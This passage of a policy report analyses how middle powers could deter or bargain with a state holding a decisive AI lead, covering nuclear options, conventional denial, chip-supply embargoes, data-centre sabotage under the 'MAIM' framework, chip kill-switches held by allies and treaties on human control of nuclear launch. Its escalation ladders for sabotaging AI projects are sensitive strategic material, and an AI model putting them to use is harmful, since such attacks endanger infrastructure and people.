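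An American AI lead would strengthen such threats. Washington could cut off AI models, cloud computing and intelligence, as well as withholding reactor fuel and withdrawing troops. The American public would probably support some pressure. In a 2026 survey by the Korea Economic Institute of America, 71 per cent of Americans opposed a South Korean bomb and 67 per cent a Japanese one, though 58 per cent supported South Korean nuclear-powered submarines, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nuclear-powered, not nuclear-armed*.

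A small nuclear arsenal would not protect South Korea or Japan from an American government that tried to coerce them. South Korean missiles cannot reach the continental United States, Japan has no ballistic missiles, and American forces are based in both countries and know them well. The weapons would mainly be useful against China and North Korea, which a friendly United States with a decisive AI advantage could deter more effectively.

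### What closer alignment buys and costs

If the United States has the AI lead, South Korea and Japan would probably lose less by staying close to it than by seeking nuclear weapons. They would keep their reactor fuel and export markets, and avoid the years of vulnerability before a new arsenal was ready. The American promise to defend them could also become more believable if missile defences reduced the damage the United States would suffer in a nuclear war.

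Doubts about America's willingness to defend its allies would remain even if its defences improved. The Korea Economic Institute notes that Trump recently ordered cuts to joint exercises and that his administration has floated a partial withdrawal of troops from South Korea. In the same survey, 71 per cent of Americans wanted to defend South Korea against a Northern invasion, but the president would make that decision.

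Moving closer to Washington also reduces a country's autonomy. An American general would command South Korean forces in a war, an arrangement Lee has promised to end before he leaves office in 2030. Washington has also brought trade into security discussions. When the two governments discussed the submarine talks in May 2026, the American side pressed Seoul on market barriers and the treatment of American companies, according to The Korea Herald. A country that has given up the option of building nuclear weapons has less to bargain with when Washington does this.

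Access to American AI would probably become part of the same bargain. South Korea and Japan want models as good as those the US military uses, for missile defence, intelligence and protecting their own networks. In return they can offer bases, shipyards and factories, in addition to their importance to the chip supply. Forethought thinks this exchange might be enough to keep middle powers rich and relevant, because much of AI's economic value comes only when firms combine it with factories, labour and know-how, most of which are outside the United States.

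Relying on American AI would leave South Korea and Japan vulnerable because access is easy to withdraw. A company can close an account in a minute, whereas moving 28,500 American troops out of South Korea would take months and Congress might resist it. A country that only rents its AI also has nothing in reserve, unlike a naval reactor, which keeps running on the fuel already in its core. Seoul and Tokyo could reduce the danger by insisting on copies of the models that run on their own computers, though these copies would fall behind if the updates stopped.

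South Korea and Japan are moving closer to Washington while keeping the option of building nuclear weapons. A South Korean enrichment plant would serve the alliance's civil nuclear trade and also shorten the path to a bomb. Japan's civil nuclear programme has had the same dual use for decades. The ability to build a bomb gives Washington a reason to keep its promises and provokes China less than a weapons programme would. But it offers little protection against a sudden AI lead, because building a usable nuclear force would still take years and the leading state could see the work begin.

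## Can conventional defences deter a military with superior AI?

South Korea and Japan can buy missiles, drones and mines without leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty or running a secret nuclear programme. These weapons deter by denial if an attacker expects them to defeat an invasion, or to make it take more time and lives than the gains would justify. They don't have to match the attacker's forces, because an invader's ships and armoured columns are large targets that must move along predictable routes, while the defender can stay hidden until they come within range.

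A small state makes the most of its conventional defences by buying many cheap weapons, scattering them and moving them often. Bunkers and decoys use up the attacker's munitions. Reserves of people and ammunition keep the defence going beyond the first weeks, by which time a stronger attacker hopes to have won.

A rough measure of such a defence is the number of weapons, multiplied by the share that survive the opening attack and by the share of the survivors that hit a target. The figures in the table are illustrative.

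| Attacker | Defender's weapons | Survive | Hit a target | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI lead | 1,000 | 60% | 10% | 60 |
| Finds more of the weapons on the ground | 1,000 | 20% | 10% | 20 |
| Also shoots down more of them in flight | 1,000 | 20% | 3% | 6 |
| The same, against ten times as many weapons | 10,000 | 20% | 3% | 60 |

An invasion fleet would probably survive six hits, but sixty could wreck it. If its weapons are cheap enough, a defender can make up for a much lower chance of each one hitting by using more of them. At $250,000 each, roughly the price of a Ukrainian sea drone, 10,000 weapons would cost $2.5 billion, a small fraction of Lord West's estimate for a British replacement for Trident.

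### Ukraine at sea and Taiwan on paper

Ukraine had almost no navy when Russia invaded in February 2022. That April, two Ukrainian-made Neptune missiles sank the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. In early 2024, remote-controlled boats packed with explosives sank three more ships in five weeks, and Ukraine claimed to have sunk or disabled about a third of the fleet. Ukraine valued one of the three, the patrol ship *Sergei Kotov*, at $65 million. Even if sinking it took ten boats, the ship was worth 26 times what the attack cost.

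Russia moved most of its larger ships from Sevastopol to a port farther east, and Ukraine's seaborne grain exports recovered to near their prewar level. But the fleet kept firing cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, and sea drones could not win back occupied land. The campaign is also weak evidence about AI, because Russia had no great lead in AI and people steered the drones over satellite links.

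For Taiwan, the only evidence comes from war games. In *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham simulated a Chinese invasion 24 times for CSIS, a research institute in Washington. The invasion failed in most runs. They estimated that China would lose about 138 major ships and 155 aircraft, and that about 10,000 of its troops would die. In three weeks, the United States would typically lose two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships, and about 3,200 of its troops would die. Taiwan would lose all 26 of its frigates and destroyers.

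When Taiwan fought alone, China won. The game therefore supports denial as a way to hold out until an ally arrives, but holding out would help little if the attacker's AI lead had deterred the ally from intervening. Taiwan would also find it harder than Ukraine to get new weapons during the war, because supplies would have to cross a contested sea.

### What AI did in the war on Iran

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, pitted a weaker state against opponents with far better intelligence and AI. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the main American tool, made by Palantir. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and other data on a single map. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, and another program ranks the aircraft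 or missiles that could hit each one. Users can query the data through Claude, Anthropic's language model, which can also find patterns across thousands of detections.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. A general also credited AI with cutting the time it took to get threat warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

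It is hard to say how much AI contributed to the pace of the US strikes in Iran. Banker's *AI "държи изпити" на бойното поле в Иран* (2026) quotes a researcher who points out that the United States hit about 2,000 targets in four days, as many as the coalition against Islamic State hit in its first six months. But that coalition was fighting a very different war, with fewer aircraft and an enemy hiding among civilians. In March 2003, the coalition attacking Iraq flew about 1,700 sorties on the first day of its main bombing campaign without comparable AI software.

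The clearest evidence that AI helps a military is in the number of staff needed for targeting. CSIS cites an assessment of American exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven, a US military AI system, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Exercises can show that planning is faster, but not that the targets are the right ones or that hitting them will win a war.

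AI's role in killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, is less clear. The CIA tracked him for months, then learned of a meeting he was due to attend, according to CBS News' *CIA intelligence led to strike that killed Khamenei in Iran, source says*. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, adds that Israel had hacked traffic cameras and phone networks, and that the Americans had a human source. American cyberattacks then disrupted Iran's sensors and communications while Israeli jets bombed the compound. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) counts Khamenei among the targets struck with Maven's help on the first day. Software may well have sorted the camera footage, but the published accounts credit spies and hackers.

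Outsiders also cannot attribute the war's worst known mistake to AI. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iran counts at least 168 dead, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), while O'Connor gives 156. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says that AI tools almost certainly played some part in preparing the strike, but that the error came from old data that people had failed to check. The Pentagon has not published its findings.

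### What Iran still had

Iran fired back within hours, although its leader was dead. A US Army report calls the barrage on American bases "the most intense sustained aerial attack targeting US Forces since World War II", according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. American and allied forces intercepted most of it, but on 1 March an undetected drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* identifies it as a jet-powered Shahed, a type of one-way attack drone. An ninh Thủ đô's *Phòng không Mỹ tại Kuwait ‘bất lực’ trước UAV Iran* cites an American newspaper's estimate that Iran did up to $15 billion of damage to bases hosting American forces.

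Iran still had about half of its missile launchers at the ceasefire in early April. It then recovered around 100 more from caves and bunkers, bringing the total to about 60 per cent, according to i24NEWS's *Iran still has roughly 60% of missile arsenal, 40% of drones*. By May, American intelligence put the figure for mobile launchers at about 70 per cent. i24NEWS's *US intelligence assesses Iran retains 70% of prewar missile stockpile* attributes part of the recovery to a shortage of American bunker-busting bombs. To save some for a possible war in Asia, the Americans sealed the entrances of many underground sites instead of destroying them, and Iran reopened most of the sites.

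These figures are rough. An American estimate in November put the remaining arsenal at 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, and officials told reporters they had low confidence in it (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles*, 2026). But the figures give some idea of how much better the attackers would have had to be. The next table assumes that the attackers destroyed the same fraction of the remaining launchers every day for 38 days, then shows the effect of a faster hunt.

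| Launchers left after 38 days | If the hunt were 3 times as fast | If it were 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 22% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 34% | 3% |

So a tenfold improvement would have all but disarmed Iran. Faster software alone would not achieve this, because choosing targets does not seem to have been the bottleneck. By July the American commander had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, O'Connor reports. The remaining weapons were in places the Americans had not found or could not reach. CNA's *Iran is ending the dream of remote-controlled war* describes software that uses disturbed soil, heat and vehicle tracks to look for hidden launch sites. Even so, it finds that dispersed drones and short-range missiles on mobile launchers can survive constant surveillance. An attacker would need more sensors over each valley and many more bunker-busting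 bombs to do ten times better. An AI leader might get both if AI made weapons as cheap as Pimpale expects.

Iran's defences worked better at resisting attack than at deterring it, since the United States and Israel attacked anyway. The same is true of Ukraine's defences, which Russia expected to overcome quickly. CNA suggests that detailed AI-generated target lists may have made the war on Iran look quick and low-risk to American leaders. A small state can reduce the danger of such overconfidence by running public exercises that show how long it could hold out, though these would also provide data for its opponent's AI to analyse.

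### Which side does AI help?

The same technology can help both sides. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that software could raise drones' hit rate in Ukraine from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent by guiding them in their final approach, when jamming often cuts the link to the pilot. A defender would then need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and hit long-range bombers on their airfields. Ukraine's security service said AI took over for drones that lost their signal.

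AI can also coordinate swarms. If a defence can shoot down 50 drones in the time an attack takes to arrive, it can stop four separate waves of 50, but 150 drones will get through if all 200 arrive together. An invader could use swarms against coastal batteries, and a defender could use them against landing ships. The defender gains more when the attacker has to cross water or open country, because the attacker's ships and vehicles cannot hide there. In a long bombing campaign, the attacker has the advantage because it can strike from far away and search for the defender's weapons every day.

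Access to models matters less for drones than for intelligence and planning. Guidance software can run on a cheap chip, but a system like Maven needs powerful models on secret networks, and few companies can supply them. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. According to CSIS, a senior Pentagon official admitted that substituting other models would not be easy. A middle power that rented such a system would find it even harder to replace.

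Generous and colleagues argue that AI will also make weapons research much cheaper. They estimate that AI could generate and test a thousand new ideas for breaking codes for a few hundred dollars, while a small team of experts might spend a million dollars on one. That would help any state with good models, but they expect the state with the most computing power to gain the advantage. As of November 2025, they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

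A defender also has to replace what it loses. Ukraine says it built more than two million drones in 2024. But China supplied many of the parts, and it could stop selling them if it were the attacker or wanted to help the attacker. Iran seems to have kept enough of its industry to rebuild, according to Western intelligence assessments reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce missiles despite US-Israeli strikes*.

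Communications are a common weak point. Ukraine's sea drones relied on Starlink, an American company's satellite network, and in 2022 its owner, Elon Musk, refused to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Iran's hacked cameras and phones were used to locate its leaders. Scattered units need a way to receive orders that doesn't pass through a foreign company or an enemy's computers, and enough authority to fight if the orders stop.

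Ukraine also had time to learn. It launched its first big sea-drone raid eight months into the war, and Russia did not move most of its larger ships out of Sevastopol until about a year after that. A state with superior AI might adapt its software in days, so a small state would have to develop and practise its methods in peacetime.

### Blockades, cyberattacks and nuclear threats

Denial works best against an attacker that wants to take territory. Iran is only indirect evidence of this, because the United States has not tried to occupy it. CNA notes that American planners had long expected that toppling Iran's government would require ground troops and lead to American deaths.

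A navy can blockade a country without invading it. By 3 December the American navy had turned back 163 commercial ships, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*, and Iran's currency had fallen to a record low. Iran could hurt others in return, and was still threatening shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The newsletter *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP* counts 17 attacks on ships there in the first 25 days of November. It says oil exports from the region fell by about 20 per cent early that month, after nearly recovering to their prewar level in October. But the attacks did not reopen Iran's ports.

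Taiwan would be more vulnerable to a blockade than Iran because it imports almost all its energy. *Lights Out?* (2025) describes 26 war games about a Chinese blockade and estimates that Taiwan would run out of natural gas in about ten days and coal in about seven weeks. Larger fuel stocks would let Taiwan hold out longer, but it would still need an ally to escort ships.

Coastal missiles are useless against a cyberattack on banks or power stations. Backup equipment and manual controls would help more. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to become more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled forces, whoever wins the race to advanced AI. A middle power that cannot win the race has even more reason to follow that advice.

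A successful conventional defence may invite a nuclear threat. In 15 games about Taiwan that CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran for a 2024 report, the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was close to failing. A state with neither nuclear weapons nor a protector willing to use them would have no good response if an attacker threatened a nuclear strike on a city unless the defenders stopped fighting.

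Conventional weapons are a poor substitute for a nuclear deterrent, partly because many more of them must survive an attack to be effective. Suppose a state with superior AI destroyed 97 per cent of a middle power's 1,000 missile launchers. Armed with conventional warheads, the remaining 30 could do little to stop an invasion, but 30 nuclear warheads could destroy many cities.

For states such as Poland and South Korea, conventional defence is still worth more than a nuclear weapons programme because it can be ready sooner and gives rivals less reason to attack first. It also works against the small land grabs that a French or American nuclear guarantee is least likely to deter. Britain and France, which an AI leader is more likely to coerce than to invade, would gain more from spending the same money on protecting their submarines.

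## Can weaker states deter by threatening chip factories and data centres?

A lead in AI depends on equipment that other states help to make and some of them could destroy. The most capable models run on many thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can produce. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes roughly nine in ten of the most advanced processors. It prints them with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Two South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory that sits beside each processor, and Japan supplies most of the photoresist, a light-sensitive coating used in the printing.

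The chips then go into a few very large buildings. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) planned to put 5 gigawatts of AI computing on one 26-square-kilometre campus, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Big data centres are hard to hide, and their fences and guards can stop intruders but not missiles, as WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes.

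A weaker state could exploit this in three ways:

- withhold supplies, which the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could do;
- destroy its own factories if another state invades, a threat that suits Taiwan best;
- attack the AI leader's data centres with hackers, saboteurs or missiles.

### Withholding supplies

How soon an embargo would hurt depends on the product. The timings below are inferences from how factories and data centres use each one.

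| Product | Main supplier | When a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors | Taiwan | Within weeks or months, once deliveries on the way run out |
| Fast memory | South Korea | Within weeks or months, though Micron, an American company, could supply some |
| Photoresist | Japan | Within months, because it spoils in storage |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Over years for new machines, sooner if ASML stops servicing the old ones |

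An embargo stops the leader's computing power from growing but leaves it the chips it already has. Suppose the United States has twice as much computing power as China, and both totals are doubling every year when suppliers cut off the United States. China would catch up in one year. If the United States started with ten times as much, China would need more than three years, and the United States could use that time to build replacements. China could probably keep doubling its computing power only if the suppliers sold to it instead, and Forethought proposes that they threaten to do so.

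The suppliers also depend on the United States. ASML's most advanced machines use a light source that its subsidiary makes in San Diego, and American companies write most of the software for designing chips. Washington could answer a Dutch embargo by cutting off parts that ASML needs to build its machines.

Japan put similar pressure on South Korea in 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials during a dispute over wartime labour. The controls did not force a quick concession. South Korean factories kept running, and their owners found or developed other sources. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, after a new government in Seoul, which also wanted to work with Tokyo against North Korea, offered a compromise.

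### Taiwan's "broken nest"

In *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's chip plants if China invaded. They argued that Chinese industry relied on TSMC, so losing the plants would damage China's economy even if the invasion succeeded. They suggested an automatic trigger to make the threat believable, and a plan to evacuate the engineers.

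In Tan's formula, this threat lowers V, the value of the prize. With V and D both at 100, an attacker needed a 53 per cent chance of success. If the plants account for a fifth of Taiwan's value to China, destroying them raises the required chance to 58 per cent. If losing TSMC's chips also did 30 points of damage to China's economy, it would rise to 70 per cent. With these invented values, most of the increase comes from China's dependence on the chips.

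China depends less on TSMC than it once did, because American export controls introduced in 2022 have kept most of the best AI chips away from it. If China trailed in AI because it lacked chips, destroying TSMC would hurt the United States more than China, and some leaders in Beijing might welcome it. China also claims Taiwan for political reasons that have little to do with semiconductors.

Chen Ming-tong, then Taiwan's intelligence chief, told legislators in October 2022 that destroying Taiwan's chip plants was unnecessary, because captured plants could not make advanced chips without foreign equipment. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely. China would therefore be unlikely to capture a working factory even if Taiwan did not threaten to destroy its plants. Such a threat would add little, and carrying it out would require Taiwan's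 government to wreck the country's main industry while its people still had to live there.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state racing for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Rivals would fear a leader that controlled a vastly superior AI, and would also fear one that lost control of it. The attacks become more severe step by step:

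1. Spies read developers' messages and learn what to target.
2. Insiders tamper with models, training data or chip plants, while hackers quietly spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or a nearby power station.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy data centres or their power supply.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

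Hendrycks and his co-authors think the fourth step is probably unnecessary. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer might mistake sabotage for bad luck. They also doubt that a leader could protect itself by building underground. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

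Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals can stop a bid for dominance, and that a leading state that understands this will not make one. But sabotage that looks like an accident cannot deter anyone, because the leading state has to know that its rivals are able and willing to attack. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out the steps of escalation in advance.

### Red lines, spare computers and retaliation

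Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tests the argument with China as the attacker and the United States as the leader. He estimates a 70 per cent chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent.

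One objection is that no clear line separates an ordinary project from a dangerous one. A leader that added 6 per cent to its computing power each month would double it in a year without any alarming jump. Delaney replies that vague lines can deter too. Russia does not know exactly which intrusion would make a NATO country shoot down its aircraft, but it is more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. Small attacks can also show where the line is before anyone tries a large one.

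The leader could spread its training over many sites or move it underground, but computing is still very concentrated, and dispersing it would be slow and expensive. An attacker could also claim to have hidden malicious code in a model, which might stop the leader from trusting that model with military work.

Bombing a data centre does not erase a trained model if copies exist elsewhere, so an attack mostly delays the next model. The table shows how long the leader would need to regain the computing power it had before the attack, assuming that the total was doubling every year and that buildings and electricity are ready for new chips.

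| Share of computing destroyed | If chip deliveries continue as planned | If suppliers halve deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Under 2 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 7 months | 12 months |
| All of it | 12 months | 19 months |

Even a perfect attack would delay the leader by about a year unless the supply of chips also fell. The actual delay would be longer if the attack wrecked power stations and buildings, but the leader could use its existing models to help with the repairs.

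Copying might also make an attack unnecessary, because a rival that could steal each new model might never fall far behind. Delaney responds that China might lack the computing power to compete even with the same models, and most middle powers have far less computing power than China.

The most serious objection for a middle power is the risk of retaliation. Delaney thinks even China, which has a larger arsenal and economy than any middle power, would hesitate to strike American soil. If Britain were half as likely as China to attack effectively, and the United States were half as likely to give way to Britain as to China, his estimate of 25 per cent would fall to about 6 per cent.

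### What a middle power could carry out

Britain and France have intelligence agencies capable of the first two steps, and perhaps the third. If Britain acted against an American developer, it would risk the partnership that gives it missile warning and services its Trident missiles. The Netherlands has a different option, because ASML's engineers regularly service the machines that make the leader's chips. They could hide a fault in those machines, much as the United States could in Trident, but ASML's customers would never trust it again once they found out.

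A physical attack on the United States by an ally is close to absurd. Britain's long-range conventional missile, the American-made Tomahawk, has a range of about 1,600 km and could reach almost any American data centre from a submarine off the coast, but Britain would be attacking the country that supplies the missile. France's naval cruise missile has a range of about 1,000 km, too short to reach data centres deep inland. Both countries' ballistic missiles carry nuclear warheads, so firing one at an isolated data centre would look like the start of a nuclear war.

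If China led in AI, middle powers could help the United States with spying and sabotage. South Korean missiles could reach data centres in eastern China, but Seoul would then have to rely on American protection against Chinese retaliation. Whichever country led, supply restrictions and quiet sabotage are the parts of MAIM that a middle power could plausibly carry out.

### What happened to Gulf data centres in 2026

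Iran has provided the only real test of physical attacks. On 1 March 2026, the day after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of that size (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

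AWS divides each region into at least three zones, so the others can take over if one fails. The attack disabled two of the three zones in the UAE. Several large banks, a ride-hailing company and payment firms reported disruption. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it handled American military work. AWS would not comment, and an American contractor said the United States keeps its classified work in data centres at home.

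Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). It was still repairing the other two UAE zones. By then, service from the damaged sites had been missing or impaired for more than six months, but most customers had resumed work from other regions (The National, *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network*, 2026).

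Iran also made threats before acting. On 31 March the Revolutionary Guards declared 18 American companies legitimate targets, according to MGR Online's *วิเคราะห์คำขู่ "อิหร่าน" เล็งทำลายศูนย์ข้อมูล AI สตาร์เกต 30,000 ล้านดอลล์ใน UAE* (2026). Three days later a video showed the site of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data centre that OpenAI and its partners are building near Abu Dhabi. According to Punto Informatico's *Iran minaccia di colpire un data center Stargate ad Abu Dhabi* (2026), Iran threatened to destroy it if President Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iranian power stations. The same article reports that Iran had already hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but Reuters' September account of the damage lists only the Amazon sites.

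There is little sign that these strikes and threats deterred Washington. The strikes of 1 March did not stop a bombing campaign that lasted 38 days. A ceasefire followed within days of the Stargate video, but Iran was also blocking the Strait of Hormuz and firing at Gulf states, so nobody can isolate the video's effect.

The attacks had more influence on the UAE. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the Emirati government was likely to split the 5-gigawatt campus into a network of sites. It was also considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, halls inside mountains. Work on the first gigawatt was continuing, and G42, the Emirati company in charge, said the project was going as planned. The attacks had therefore pushed the UAE towards data centres that would be harder to destroy, but had not stopped it from building them.

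Iran has now repeated the threat. Cook (2026), in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, reported on 30 November that Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, promised the "greatest economic crisis of the century" if the United States attacks again. A crisis on that scale looks far-fetched. The March strikes caused only local disruption, and the first stage of Stargate UAE is 200 megawatts, worth about $6 billion at the project's average price per megawatt. A wider attack could frighten investors in AI companies, but Gulf states would suffer most of the direct damage.

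### An off-switch in allied hands

Even if Washington agrees to give allied suppliers access to AI in exchange for chips, it could withdraw that access once the United States can make everything itself. Forethought credits the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with a possible remedy. The allies would keep an agreed means of disabling American data centres and use it if Washington broke the bargain. A related idea is to put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as orbit.

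The least violent version would be electronic. Chips could be built to stop working unless they received a fresh code every month, and the allies would hold the keys. Suppose there are five allies, and each has a 2 per cent chance a year of shutting the chips down wrongly, through error, theft of its key or a reckless government. In a dispute, each has an even chance of yielding to American pressure.

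| Who must agree to a shutdown | Chance of a wrongful shutdown each year | Chance that the allies could act in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Any one ally | 10% | 97% |
| Any three | Less than 0.01% | 50% |
| All five | Almost none | 3% |

The United States might tolerate the three-ally rule for commercial services, but it is very unlikely to accept any such rule for computers that its armed forces need in war, because an enemy that stole the keys could disable those computers. The United States would also have the chips themselves, so its engineers, with much better AI than their allies, could look for a way to remove the lock, or secretly build data centres with unlocked chips.

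Hosting data centres gives a state a more believable threat, because a government can already cut the electricity to a data centre on its own soil. If allies hosted 30 per cent of American computing, switching it off would set the United States back four or five months of growth on the assumptions used earlier. That is enough to make Washington hesitate to withdraw access, and nobody would have to bomb an ally. However, the host would also lose the use of those computers, and Washington might keep its most important work at home to avoid the risk.

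### Before the leader can do without its suppliers

Pimpale argues that supply cuts and sabotage work only if they come early, before the leader has trained AI that is capable enough. But a threat of violence is hardest to believe early on, because a project that is years from giving anyone a decisive advantage looks like ordinary commerce, and few governments would risk war to stop it. By the time the danger is obvious, the leader may have spare copies of its models, dispersed data centres and better defences.

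This problem is smaller for supply restrictions because governments can impose them gradually and reverse them. Restrictions can also last for years. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese prototype could produce the necessary light but had not yet made a working chip. An AI leader might develop substitutes faster, especially if AI did much of the engineering, but it would still have to build and test precise equipment.

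The United States has already started to reduce its dependence on Taiwanese chips. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024 and is expanding there. Those plants still need Dutch machines and Japanese materials, so the Netherlands and Japan may keep their leverage longer than Taiwan. To use it, they would have to settle the terms of their access to AI while American companies still need further deliveries from them, and agree with each other that neither will fill the gap if the other stops selling.

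## What could middle powers gain from arms control and rules on human control of launch?

A treaty would not make an enemy of the AI leader, as embargoes and sabotage would, but the leader would have to be persuaded to sign. Middle powers could seek agreements that keep people in charge of nuclear launches, or that limit the weapons and sensors that threaten small arsenals. Most nuclear states already say they accept human control. Limits on those weapons and sensors would help Britain and France far more than a rule on human control, but the most important one, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, ended in 2002.

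### What the nuclear states have promised

Britain, France and the United States made the best-known commitment in August 2022, in a joint paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, they promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the joint paper does not mention AI. Britain had been more explicit that June, when it promised in its defence AI strategy to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI.

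In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is narrower than the 2022 promise, which also covers the work of informing that decision.

Russia, India and Pakistan have made similar statements, but the Arms Control Association lists none from Israel or North Korea. India repeated its position at the UN in October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Russia says human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition.

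The Netherlands and South Korea have led the wider diplomacy on military AI. They started the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits, first held in The Hague in 2023. The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that repeated the 2022 wording on nuclear weapons. Britain, France, the United States and Pakistan endorsed it, but China did not. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

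The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without a consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026) and added no collective commitment. But France, Russia and the United States restated their positions in their national reports, and the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases".

### The General Assembly vote of December 2025

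Mexico, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta proposed the first UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, and the United Nations lists Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland among the later sponsors. None of these countries relies on an American nuclear guarantee.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Such resolutions are not binding, but this one put the subject on the agenda for the following year.

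The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained. Japan also abstained. No European or Asian ally that relies on the American guarantee voted against the resolution.

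Britain and France therefore voted against a principle they had endorsed three years earlier. The French delegate, speaking for all three Western nuclear powers, said the text did not sufficiently reflect the benefits of AI, and then repeated the 2022 promise (*Explanation of vote*, 2025). The three governments may also have disliked the text's demand for oversight of their most secret systems and its statement that total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use.

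The United States, Britain and France split over a broader resolution on military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea first proposed in 2024. Only Russia and North Korea opposed it that year, according to the United Nations. In 2025 the United States, Israel and Burundi also opposed it, while Britain and France did not. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's objection that the resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

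### What human control leaves open

The Arms Control Association distinguishes a human "in the loop", who must approve an action, from one "on the loop", who can stop it but need not approve it. The nuclear states have not agreed on definitions or on limits to how AI may be used before a human approves an action, and they are not discussing how to enforce the principle of human control.

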